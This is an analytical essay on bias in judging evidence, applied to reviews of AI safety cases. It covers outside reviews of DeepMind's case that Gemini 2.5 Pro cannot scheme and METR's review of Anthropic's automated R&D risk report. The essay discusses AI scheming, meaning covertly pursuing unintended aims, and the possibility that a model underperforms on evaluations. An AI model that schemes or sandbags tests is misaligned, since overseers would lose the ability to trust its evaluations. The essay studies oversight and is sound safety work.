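The mistake is hard to notice because "the testing is probably unsound" looks like an observation about the testing. Martin may sincerely believe he found the weakness in the report, when his judgment came mostly from his prior belief.

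### Sources with a record

A source's record can justify a different judgement in a similar way. Suppose that flawed studies from one developer don't err at random but give the verdict "safe" 90% of the time, perhaps because its staff stop checking when the news is good. A reviewer who starts at 0.5 should respond to its reports differently from those of a neutral laboratory whose studies are sound equally often:

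| | After "safe" | After "not safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral laboratory | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Developer whose flawed studies lean towards "safe" | 0.75 | 0.09 |

The figures are the reviewer's probability that the system is safe. A reviewer has reason to trust the developer less than the laboratory when it reports that the system is safe, and to trust it more when it reports that the system is unsafe. Eidels (2023), in *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, asks a similar question about whether a result that supports the researchers' own theory carries the same weight as one that refutes it. On the assumptions used here, the supporting result carries less weight if researchers' errors tend to favour their theory. This argument therefore doesn't justify distrusting a developer's unfavourable results along with its favourable ones.

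A source's record also has to be based on something other than whether the reviewer agrees with the source. If Martin considers a laboratory unreliable because its last three reports contradicted his views, he is counting his prior twice. The repeat measurements in Gujarat gave the regulator a proper record because they showed which auditors had reported false readings. A Nobel Prize is also a kind of record, but it gives a reviewer little extra information about a step that the manuscript already explains.

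### Did the students really polarise?

Lord, Ross and Lepper had students read two conflicting studies of the death penalty. They did not object to people trusting a study more because it fits what they have good reason to believe. They thought the students' mistake was to interpret the evidence in light of a belief and then use it to strengthen that same belief, which is double counting.

Double counting could also explain why those students reported more extreme opinions afterwards. Suppose a reviewer who puts the probability of safety at 0.9 reads two separate reports with opposite verdicts, which the reviewer trusted equally before reading them. The reports cancel out, so the reviewer should end at 0.9. A reviewer who counts the prior twice ends at about 0.96 after reading "not safe" first and 0.97 after reading "safe" first. One who started at 0.1 and makes the same mistake ends at about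 0.03 or 0.04, depending on the order, so the two reviewers move further apart after reading the same mixed evidence.

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly thinks Lord, Ross and Lepper were too lenient. He argues that if a justified belief entitled people to discount later evidence, their conclusions would depend on the order in which the evidence arrived. For example, if two equally reliable experts disagreed, a person might side with the one whose office was nearer, simply because they heard from that expert first.

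This is a good objection to judging each study once and never returning to it, but correct use of Bayes' rule avoids the problem. Suppose a reviewer reads the "safe" report first and gives it a 0.80 chance of being sound. After reading the contrary report, the reviewer should lower that chance to 0.75, because each report is also evidence about the other. The final probabilities are the same whichever report the reviewer reads first.

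It's less certain that people polarise at all. Kelly treated polarisation as well confirmed, but Lord, Ross and Lepper had asked students to report how their opinions had changed, which is a weaker measure than comparing their opinions before and after. Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, made that comparison with 124 students in California. Each student rated their opinions on six issues, such as animal testing and school uniforms, then read six arguments on each of three issues. The arguments were all in favour on one issue, all against on another and evenly split on the third.

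The students rated arguments they agreed with as better, and the gap grew with the strength of their opinions. Yet their opinions moved towards the one-sided arguments they read, and a mixed set left the average opinion unchanged. Opinions also drifted towards the middle, even on issues where students had read nothing, so some of the drift was probably noise in the ratings. These results fit Anglin's findings. However, these were short debating arguments, and a scientific study gives a reader more to criticise.

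### When extra scrutiny is fair

Kelly is more forgiving of people who examine unwelcome evidence more closely. He imagines Cebes, a character in one of Plato's dialogues, who doubts that human souls are immortal and hears Socrates argue that they are. If Cebes reasons that the argument must have a flaw because its conclusion is false, he is being dogmatic. But if his doubt makes him listen harder and he notices that Socrates has used a word in two senses, that ambiguity is his reason for rejecting the argument. It would be just as good a reason if a believer in immortality had noticed it.

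Kelly extends this to rival explanations. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour. A supporter of the penalty sees the explanation they expected and looks no further. An opponent looks for another explanation and might find that the neighbour has far more young men. An opponent who finds this is right to give the murder figures less weight than the supporter, who never thought of it. Kelly argues that scientists also work this way, spending much more effort on observations that conflict with an accepted theory than on those that fit it.

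However, he thinks people who know about this habit should correct for it. Over the years they will have collected many objections to the views they reject and few to the views they hold, so they should be less confident in their own views.

Martin could make such a correction if he knew what fraction of a report's flaws he catches in a given time. Suppose he catches a third in the first hour and a third of the rest in the second, or five-ninths in total. If he finds two flaws in one hour in a report he likes, he can estimate that it has about six. If he finds five in two hours in a report he dislikes, he can estimate that it has nine. The disliked report is probably still worse, but by a ratio of nine to six rather than five to two.

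### A wish or an expectation

Switching a study's conclusion changes both whether readers wanted the result and whether they expected it. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (2019), James Druckman and Mary McGrath point out that people who only want to be accurate will still judge climate evidence differently if they start with different priors or trust different sources. Much of the evidence that researchers had attributed to motivated reasoning is therefore also consistent with people trying to be accurate.

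Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, make a similar objection to two standard designs. One varies whether identical methods lead to a politically welcome or unwelcome conclusion. The other varies whether a friendly or hostile political source endorses identical information. Both designs require *excludability*, which means that the random assignment affects people's answers only through the cause being studied, in this case political motivation. But the assignment also changes how plausible the study looks.

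This criticism applies to the claim that a wish caused the difference in judgment, not to the finding that judgments differ by conclusion or source. *Of preferences and priors* came closer to showing whether wishes are responsible by measuring hopes and expectations separately. But it couldn't assign hopes at random, so other differences between people with different hopes might explain part of what it found.

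Druckman hasn't abandoned motive as an explanation. *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather* (Bayes, Druckman and Molden, 2026) reviews research that attributes political division over climate change to motivated reasoning. But *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) found no evidence for that explanation in an experiment with 4,000 American adults. Stoetzer and Zimmermann had expected to find some, and a journal had reviewed their plan before they collected the data.

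### News that carries no information

If a reader thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, a study's conclusion about it gives the reader no information about whether the study is sound. Thaler (2020) built an experiment around this fact in *The Fake News Effect*. He gave about 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers and asked for a number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. For example, he told them that the US murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked them to guess the rate for 2016.

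Suppose a participant guesses 60. The computer then sends a message that the answer is either greater than 60 or less than 60. The message comes from either "True News", which is always right, or "Fake News", which is always wrong. The participant estimates the chance that it came from True News.

By choosing 60, the participant indicates that "greater" and "less" are equally likely to be true. True News would therefore send "greater" half the time, and so would Fake News, since it reverses the truth. Neither message helps identify its source, so a person who follows Bayes' rule gives the same estimate after either one, whatever they believed about Obama and crime. But someone who wants the rate to be high will trust "greater" more.

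In Thaler's experiment, participants rated messages that suited their political party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The gap appeared on eight of nine political topics and was larger among strong partisans. Ratings for messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between, which suggests that people trusted welcome messages too much and unwelcome ones too little. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same main results.

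The logic holds only if people report their midpoint correctly. Some may have given an average instead, which differs from the midpoint if their beliefs are lopsided. Thaler therefore looked at people whose guess lay exactly halfway between the lower and upper bounds they gave, and found about the same gap.

An alternative explanation that is harder to dismiss is that people guess hastily, then reconsider when they see the message and shift towards their party's usual answer. The message would then no longer be uninformative. Participants spent almost equal time on welcome and unwelcome messages (14.6 and 14.8 seconds), so they don't seem to have thought harder about one kind than the other. But they could still have shifted in the same direction after both.

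Thaler's result is still some of the clearest evidence that people's wishes can influence how much they trust a source in a setting where their prior beliefs shouldn't. It doesn't show how much wishes matter in expert review, because his participants were members of the public recruited online, and they judged one-line messages about politics, with no methods to assess.

### Errors, disclosed methods and payment

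Errors planted in every version of a paper can help show whether reviewers are inferring flaws from their prior beliefs or reading one version more closely than another. Those beliefs may justify suspecting that a study with an unwelcome result has hidden flaws. But Emerson's errors were visible in both versions, so hidden flaws can't explain why reviewers reported twice as many planted errors in the paper that found no difference.

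Reading one report more closely than another may still be a sensible use of time. With the figures in the first table, a "not safe" report has a 60% chance of coming from a flawed study and a "safe" report only 20%, so an hour spent on the "not safe" report is probably more likely to find a flaw. But about 67% of the "not safe" verdicts are wrong, compared with 2.5% of the "safe" ones. If acting on a wrong "safe" verdict does more than 27 times as much harm as acting on a wrong "not safe" one, accepting a "safe" verdict unchecked carries the greater expected harm. Error counts can't show whether reviewers made this calculation, followed their expectations or disliked the result.

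Reviewers have less to infer when a report fully discloses its methods. If it states that a computer assigned patients to treatments at random, they don't have to guess from the result whether the assignment was proper. In Koehler's study, scientists' agreement with a result affected their ratings less on specific questions like this than on general ones, as we would expect if the general effect came partly from inferences about what the report left out.

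But disclosure is never complete. A reviewer can always suspect that the researchers didn't do what they wrote, and a very surprising result makes that suspicion more reasonable. Even if the ratings differ where nothing is in doubt, the cause could be either that reviewers want a particular conclusion to be true or confirmation bias without any such wish.

Paying people for accurate answers tests whether they know better than they say. If the gap between versions shrinks when reviewers are paid for accuracy, some of them were probably expressing loyalty or not trying very hard. A gap caused by a sincere and well-founded prior should remain, but so should one caused by a motive that people don't notice, as the private valuations in Moore and colleagues' experiment suggest.

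The payment also has to be large enough to matter. Thaler's participants could win a $10 bonus, and better estimates raised their chances. But under his scoring rule, an estimate that was off by 4.5 points, half the average gap, reduced a participant's expected winnings by well under a cent. Their bias may have persisted because it lost them so little money.

Experimenters can pay for accuracy only when someone knows the right answer. Thaler knew which source had sent each message, and researchers who plant errors know where they are. There is no known right answer for a study's overall quality, or for whether a new AI system is safe enough, so experimenters can't use payment to directly test the judgements that leave reviewers the most freedom.

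## Reviews of AI developers' safety cases and evaluation reports

Reviewers have no known correct answer to check when deciding whether an AI model is safe enough, so they have to rely on judgement. In the invented hacking report, a model completed six of 40 tasks, and Ruth's copy ended with the verdict "safe to release". She has to make several choices before she can agree or disagree with that verdict, and each could lean towards reassurance or alarm.

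### Choices the report leaves open

Ruth has to settle what the verdict "safe to release" means. It could mean that the model won't help amateurs break into small businesses, or that it won't help an army break into a power grid. It could refer to the model alone or to the model with a web browser and a day to work. The 40 tasks may provide a lot of evidence about the narrowest of these claims and almost none about the broadest.

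Ruth also has to explain the 34 failures. The model may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it a broken tool or confusing instructions. Successes are less ambiguous, because a model that breaks into a test network has usually shown that it can. So she has good reason to demand more evidence for "safe" than for "not safe". But she can always think of another thing the testers might have tried, and she can't determine from the report when to stop asking for more.

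Thresholds set in advance leave similar room for judgment. Suppose the company had decided to accept any success rate below 25%. This model scored 15%, but with only 40 tasks, its true rate on tasks of this kind could be anywhere from about 7% to 29% (a 95% interval). A reviewer inclined to reassure could accurately cite the 15%, and one inclined to alarm could accurately cite the 29%. Either could also argue that 25% was the wrong limit.

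If the developer has redacted a page, Ruth has to guess whether it would change her mind. She might assume that it is reassuring, as some of Mahoney's referees assumed that the missing results were good, or she might suspect that it is damaging. A reviewer with full access can remove some of this guesswork, though readers still have to trust that reviewer's judgment of what is important. METR (2026) saw the unredacted text of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and judged the redactions by four criteria. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions that it notes.

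Finally, Ruth has to decide when her remaining doubts are small enough. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases and similar arguments. All used independent or peer review, and 12 had used defeaters to challenge an argument. Some had reservations about review, and one was uncomfortable with how much faith people put in it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building such arguments, recommends competent outside reviewers as a defence against confirmation bias, but warns that excessive caution can lead people to collect unnecessary evidence and even reject good systems.

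### A null result that the developer wants

A report that a model lacks a dangerous ability is statistically a null result. Reviewers in the experiments by Emerson and by Chopra and colleagues marked null results down. This finding may not carry over to reviewers of AI evaluations, because an AI developer hopes for a null result on a test for dangerous abilities, while a drug company usually hopes that its trial will find an effect.

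People may dislike null results because they see them as failed studies. If so, they may not dislike the result "no dangerous ability found", which sounds like a success. But an evaluator who has spent months looking for a danger might still see that result as a failure.

When a company-funded drug trial finds that the drug works, reviewers' preference for positive results should raise its rating and their distrust of the company should lower it. When an AI developer reports that its model is harmless, the result is null and favors the company, so both tendencies could lower the rating. An allegiance effect could raise it if the developer hired the reviewer. Experiments on surgeons, economists and physicians can't show how these influences combine in a review of an AI model.

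Some suspicion of null results is also reasonable, because failed attempts are weak evidence unless there are many of them. If a model fails a task 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, since a model with that rate would do so about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. Real evaluation reports may be less precise than Emerson's and Chopra's invented studies, so a reviewer who gives a null result a low rating could be responding to a weak test rather than to an unwelcome conclusion.

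### "Safe anyway"

Safety engineers worried about arguments for welcome conclusions long before AI developers began writing safety cases. In 2006 Britain lost a military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry, the Nimrod Review (2009), severely criticised the aircraft's safety case. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes his finding that the case took nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce and still missed the key dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) reports Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

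Thirty years of flying is real evidence, and a high prior was reasonable. But much of that record came from when the aircraft was younger, so it was weaker evidence about faults that come with age. The safety case was also supposed to check the assumption that the aircraft was safe. If the people writing it used that assumption to decide where not to look, anyone who treated the finished document as fresh evidence counted the 30 years twice.

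Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a speech that the military's safety cases had led to a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He said that they neglected ageing and that audits examined only the process. Such an auditor can confirm that the authors followed every step without noticing that they missed a danger. His review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", but according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected that approach.

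The engineer Nancy Leveson made a more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), which defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Hawkins summarises her objection as being that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't. They are under more pressure to do this if they write the case after the system is finished. In principle, a safety case has to overcome a presumption that the system is unsafe, but Leveson worries that the people writing it start by presuming that the system is safe.

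In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) quoted a message in which Andrew Rae reported that Leveson worried about reviewers as well as authors. She had suggested that a regulator who receives a safety case may adopt its authors' way of thinking instead of challenging it. Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, it doesn't badly affect "DERs" in civil aviation, the engineers whom the US regulator authorises to approve designs on its behalf. His question assumes that it doesn't, but a good safety record can't establish this, because DERs' work is only one of many reasons why aircraft are safe.

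In a reply to Leveson's paper that shares its title, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Wilkinson accepts her point about confirmation bias. He says this bias is why Britain and Australia have a regulator rigorously challenge each offshore oil company's safety case. He also argues that Leveson relies too heavily on the Nimrod example, and that she gives no source for her claim that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. He adds that fixed rules have a similar weakness, since they amount to a promise that whoever follows them will be safe.

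Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules improved how companies identify hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations so systematically before. But the review covered perceived benefits, and Wilkinson helped build the regimes he defends. His answer to Leveson also depends on regulators judging the evidence evenly, which she doubted.

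Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, take a position between the two, although they work on safety cases themselves. They reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. They found almost no serious research on whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same money. Major accidents are too rare to answer the question, and companies won't build the same system twice to compare methods.

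Reviewers who have learned to distrust safety arguments can make the opposite mistake and conclude that a system is dangerous because the argument for its safety is flawed. That conclusion is often wrong. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a message on the same mailing list, points out that some systems with badly flawed safety arguments turn out to be acceptably safe. The flaws remove a reason to believe that the system is safe, which matters much less if there are other reasons to believe it.

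Feakins and colleagues think work on AI safety cases risks repeating the "paper safety" mistake. In aerospace, they write, engineers call an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the argument. Safety cases for AI mostly argue after development that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues accept that the people who write these cases test rigorously and don't intend to produce a rubber stamp. But reviewers have more freedom in judging an argument that relies so much on null results than one that also rests on design, because they have to decide what each null result means.

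### Six reviewers and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need both great skill at acting unnoticed and some awareness of its own situation to do this, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

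In April 2026 six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each had spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody would just adopt a colleague's opinion. Then they checked the logic of each step, made their own list of ways severe harm could occur, and weighed the test results. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case fails.

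The reviewers praised the case for its clear structure and commended DeepMind for releasing the tests publicly. But they found important gaps, and several of their findings depended on choices they had to make themselves.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they listed 14 purposes it might have had. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision and found much missing, including a description of the complete system and an estimate of the remaining risk. It might have done much better if judged as a research paper, and the reviewers called it an excellent example for trying out their review process.

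DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" either, and had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts. Drawing on a New York law and British government guidance, the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also noted that "internal deployment" might mean deployment to DeepMind's own staff or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The wider reading increases the possible harm, so it requires stronger evidence.

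The reviewers then challenged DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, which they thought rested on an intuitive analogy. They offered two "especially clear" counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital led to losses of more than $460 million. Knight Capital's losses were less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike example clearly counts. Both events were also accidents, so while they refute the premise as DeepMind worded it, they are weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage, which DeepMind was mainly discussing.

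The reviewers thought the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini didn't reliably show the abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use. They gave these ratings in words because numerical ratings would have been highly subjective. They also objected that DeepMind had not proved that the model performed as well as it could on the tests. They thought tests of behaviour alone can't provide enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision, even if the model fails every test.

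The reviewers disclose that they deliberately tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, a technique Leveson recommends to counter authors' confirmation bias. This is a sensible way to find flaws, but the number they list is a poor measure of how bad the safety case is.

The reviewers' final judgment matched their first impression that the case was incomplete, and many of the faults listed in the final report appeared in their early notes. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety engineering saw problems sooner. The record would look the same whether the faults were obvious to experts or an early impression guided the next six weeks of analysis.

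Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the review, also helped create Assurance 2.0, the method it used. The review concludes that the method worked well. At least one reviewer therefore had a reason to hope that the method would uncover problems, though this doesn't make any of the review's objections wrong.

### METR and a survey of 16 people

METR had far more contact with the company it reviewed. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic focused on AI research because it knew that field best and expected signs of automation to appear there early.

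Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. When a developer's tests can no longer show that a model lacks an ability, its case for safety rests more on opinion, which reviewers then have to judge too. The same difficulty affected the company's next report, which still rated this risk "low" but with less confidence, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

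METR began its review on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic shared non-public material with a small team and let the team discuss it with staff in a joint chat channel. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. In the original version, METR judged the report as it stood, and in the updated one it allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing from the reviews.

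METR had several objections to the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box.
- The title and introduction made it clear that Anthropic would use the answers to help decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this might lead people to understate what the model could do.
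- METR's own earlier research had found that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work.
- Sixteen answers are few, although METR considered this a minor issue.

Five of the 16 employees had initially given an answer that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them and reported that the five had misunderstood the question or changed their minds on reflection. METR called this follow-up a minor issue too, because employees might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation, but it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

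The procedure would be lopsided even without any pressure, because Anthropic questioned only those whose answers were unwelcome. If a fifth of the other 11 had also misunderstood the question and would have given a more worrying answer after a conversation, Anthropic would have missed about two such answers. Edwards and Smith's students examined arguments in the same one-sided way. Anthropic may simply have wanted to clear up the answers that could have changed its decision, however.

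METR also objected to the argument built on the survey, saying Anthropic hadn't shown that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. It added that ruling out full automation wasn't enough, because AI progress could speed up greatly if models ran all the experiments while people still chose the research direction.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the lack of credible accounts, after months of public use, of the model automating a key field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone.

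The two versions of the review differ mainly on one survey answer. Anthropic had reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five people it contacted had never directly answered the question. METR called this a significant issue in the original version. It dropped the issue from the updated version, along with a minor one, because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. Its overall verdict was the same in both. METR knew about the missing answer only because Anthropic had told it, so a reviewer without such close contact would have had no way to find the error.

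METR assessed the quality of the argument separately from the truth of the conclusion, which helps readers avoid counting the same evidence twice. But its grades for "analytical rigor" mix the two. An issue is "critical" if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion, and "significant" if it is serious but does not. METR says that without the outside evidence it might have called some of these issues critical. The same flaw in the same survey can therefore get a milder grade because METR believes the conclusion on other grounds. METR states its definitions, but a reader who assumes the grade measures only Anthropic's reasoning will think the reasoning is better than METR found it.

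### Neither review has a comparison

The reviewers who worked at a distance wrote a long list of failings, while METR, which had access and a continuing relationship with the developer, accepted the conclusion. This difference may not reflect leniency or harshness, because the reviews covered different models, claims and documents, and used different standards. METR could also resolve doubts by asking questions, so it may have had fewer left.

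A single review can't show whether the conclusion affected the reviewers' judgment, because each reviewer saw only one conclusion. Even if every criticism was correct, the six reviewers might have accepted the same stealth tests more readily if Gemini had passed them and DeepMind had concluded that it was dangerous, and METR might have graded the survey differently if the 16 employees had thought the model could replace a colleague.

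METR's two versions don't supply the missing comparison either. The same people wrote both, they knew what would change, and the developer and the main conclusion stayed the same. The versions show how METR responded to a correction, but not how it would have responded to a different result or developer.

There seems to be no published experiment that gave reviewers two versions of the same safety case. The nearest study, *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015), tested whether the notation used to write a safety case influences the structure of its argument. It cites research suggesting that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. The experiment concerned how people set out an argument, so it can't show how reviewers judge a finished one.

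The evidence about names comes from neighbouring fields. The computer scientists in Tomkins and colleagues' conference study are probably the closest to AI researchers, but they weren't judging whether a company's product was dangerous.

### Camps among AI researchers

AI researchers disagree about how dangerous advanced AI will be, and some belong to groups that hold a view on it. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that confirmation bias makes people in the field anywhere from slightly to very overconfident. The author thinks bias has more influence where there is less direct evidence, as in predictions about future AI. This is one person's opinion, but it fits Koehler's finding that the agreement effect was larger on general questions.

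Group loyalty could make an engineer whose friends all work for AI developers less worried about AI, and a researcher whose friends are worried about it more so. Either could also be right, since the researcher may know more about a danger after studying it for years, and the engineer may know better what the models can't do.

A reviewer's employer is a poor guide to what the reviewer believes. Some employees of AI companies are very worried about their companies' products, and some critics of those companies, such as Bak-Coleman, think predictions of catastrophe are nonsense. An experiment would therefore need to ask reviewers for their views directly.

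### An experiment for AI reviewers

Such an experiment could use the hacking report. Every copy would describe the same 40 tasks in the same words and apply the same threshold, fixed in advance, under which a model that completes 20 or more tasks counts as not safe to release. In half of the copies, the model would complete 14 tasks and the verdict would be "safe". In the other half, it would complete 26 and the verdict would be "not safe". Both results are six tasks from the threshold and have a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points. Half of the copies with each verdict would name one developer, and the rest would name another that reviewers in a pilot study trusted much less. The experimenters would randomly assign reviewers to the four resulting versions.

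Some weeks earlier, as part of a longer questionnaire, each reviewer would estimate how likely it is that a current model can do this kind of hacking. They would also say how dangerous they expect advanced AI to be, which answer they hope is true, and whether they have worked for or received money from an AI developer or a funder concerned about AI risk. The experimenters would recruit enough worried and unworried reviewers to compare the two groups.

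Every version would contain the same 12 planted errors. Four would make the model look less capable than it is, such as a time limit too short for the tasks, and four would make it look more capable, such as tasks whose solutions were already online. The last four would favour neither side, such as a sample size that changes between pages. Careful readers have good reason to look for errors that could overturn the verdict, which are those that understate capability in the "safe" version and those that overstate it in the "not safe" version. The neutral errors therefore give the fairest comparison of how closely people read.

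Reviewers would rate the methods, then say how strongly the results support one claim that is the same for everybody, and then give their probability that the model is safe. The methods ratings would be the most direct test:

| Pattern in the methods ratings | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Worried and unworried reviewers both rate the "safe" version higher | Conclusion effect towards reassurance |
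| Both groups rate the "not safe" version higher | Conclusion effect towards alarm |
| Each group rates the version it expected higher | Agreement effect |
| One developer's name raises the ratings of both versions | Source effect |
| The less trusted developer gets lower ratings only for "safe" | Source effect that depends on the conclusion |

A developer's record of overlooking bad news could justify the last pattern in the reviewers' final probabilities, but could hardly justify it in their ratings of fully described methods. If worried reviewers missed more neutral errors in the "not safe" version, and unworried reviewers missed more in the "safe" version, both groups would have the same fault of checking less carefully when they agree with the conclusion.

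The experiment would need several hundred reviewers to detect an agreement effect, but few people review AI safety cases professionally. The experimenters would probably have to add other AI researchers and safety engineers from other industries, and could then only check roughly whether practising reviewers respond in the same way. They could collect more ratings by giving each person several different reports, as Kesselheim's team did with physicians, but some participants might then guess the experiment's purpose.

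Deception is another difficulty, since an invented report that a named company's model is dangerous could leak and do real damage. The experimenters could avoid inventing results by finding two real models that completed 14 and 26 of the same tasks, and calling each of them "Model A". They would still need both companies' permission to put their names on results that weren't theirs. A company might well allow its name on the "safe" version but not the other, and the experimenters then couldn't separate the effect of its name from the effect of the verdict.

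## Review procedures that reduce the effects

Reviewers can change how they work without waiting for such an experiment. Journals, forensic laboratories and psychologists have already tried procedures that hide or delay the information that sways people, or that make people question their own ratings. Most of the evidence comes from those settings, so we can only infer how well the procedures would work on an AI safety case.

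### Hiding the source

Blinded review targets source effects by hiding authors' identities, so that reviewers can't favour or penalise work because of who wrote it. In Okike's trial, hiding the famous surgeons' names lowered the share of reviewers who recommended acceptance by 19 percentage points. But neither that trial nor Godlee's found that blinding helped reviewers spot planted errors.

An evaluation report is hard to blind. It may include the model's price, release date and scores on public tests, which anyone in the field can match to a product. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so even a random guess would often be right.

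Blinding a whole safety case is harder still, because the developer's identity is part of the evidence. The case that Barrett and colleagues analysed relies on the claim that the developer would take its system offline within a day if the main safety claim became false. Reviewers can't judge that claim without knowing who the developer is. A coordinator could still blind the section on tests by calling the product "Model A", then reveal the name once reviewers have rated that section.

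### Judging the methods before the results

In *results-blind review*, the reviewer judges the question and the methods without seeing the results. Some journals go further with *registered reports*, in which they review the plan before the researchers collect any data and promise to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. Both procedures target every kind of conclusion effect, because a reviewer who has already rated the methods can't rate them lower for an unwelcome or null result.

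In 2021 Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. But papers were not randomly assigned to the two formats. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers may choose the format when they expect a null result. The comparison also measures what journals publish, which depends on authors as well as reviewers.

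Reviewing plans can create a different problem. In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, Gross and Bergstrom (2021) imagine an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars, when 70% of scientists are almost certain there isn't and 30% are almost certain there is. If reviewers care only about what they themselves would learn, they all give the experiment a value of zero, since each expects it to confirm what they already think. If they care about changing their colleagues' minds, each group expects the result to convert the other. The 70% then value the experiment at 0.3 and the 30% value it at 0.7, for an average of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

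This is a theoretical model, but the same could happen with AI tests. Reviewers who are sure an AI can't hack may consider a hacking test a waste of money, and so may reviewers who are sure it can. It would be better to ask them whether the test could change the mind of someone who disagrees with them.

Results-blind review suits evaluation reports, because testers can fix the tasks and thresholds before they run anything. The developer must not know the results either, because staff who had already run the tests could write a plan that they knew the model would pass. The method suits a complete safety case less well, because reviewers know the case will conclude that the model is safe, and much of the argument can't be written until the results are in.

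### Releasing information in a fixed order

A fingerprint examiner who has just studied a suspect's print may see its details in a smudge from the crime scene. In 2015 Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed *linear sequential unmasking* to prevent this. The examiner studies the crime-scene mark and records what it shows before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may later revise that record, but only within limits and with a note of what changed. The procedure mainly targets confirmation bias, but it can also be used to delay telling the examiner which side is paying.

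Support for sequential unmasking comes largely from evidence that knowing the context of a case affects analysts' judgments. In 2011 Dror and Hampikian gave 17 DNA analysts a mixed sample from a real rape case without the details of the case. The original analysts, who knew the details, had concluded that the suspect could have contributed to the sample. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and four called the sample inconclusive. But the two groups worked in different laboratories, so knowledge of the case wasn't the only difference between them. The study also didn't test sequential unmasking.

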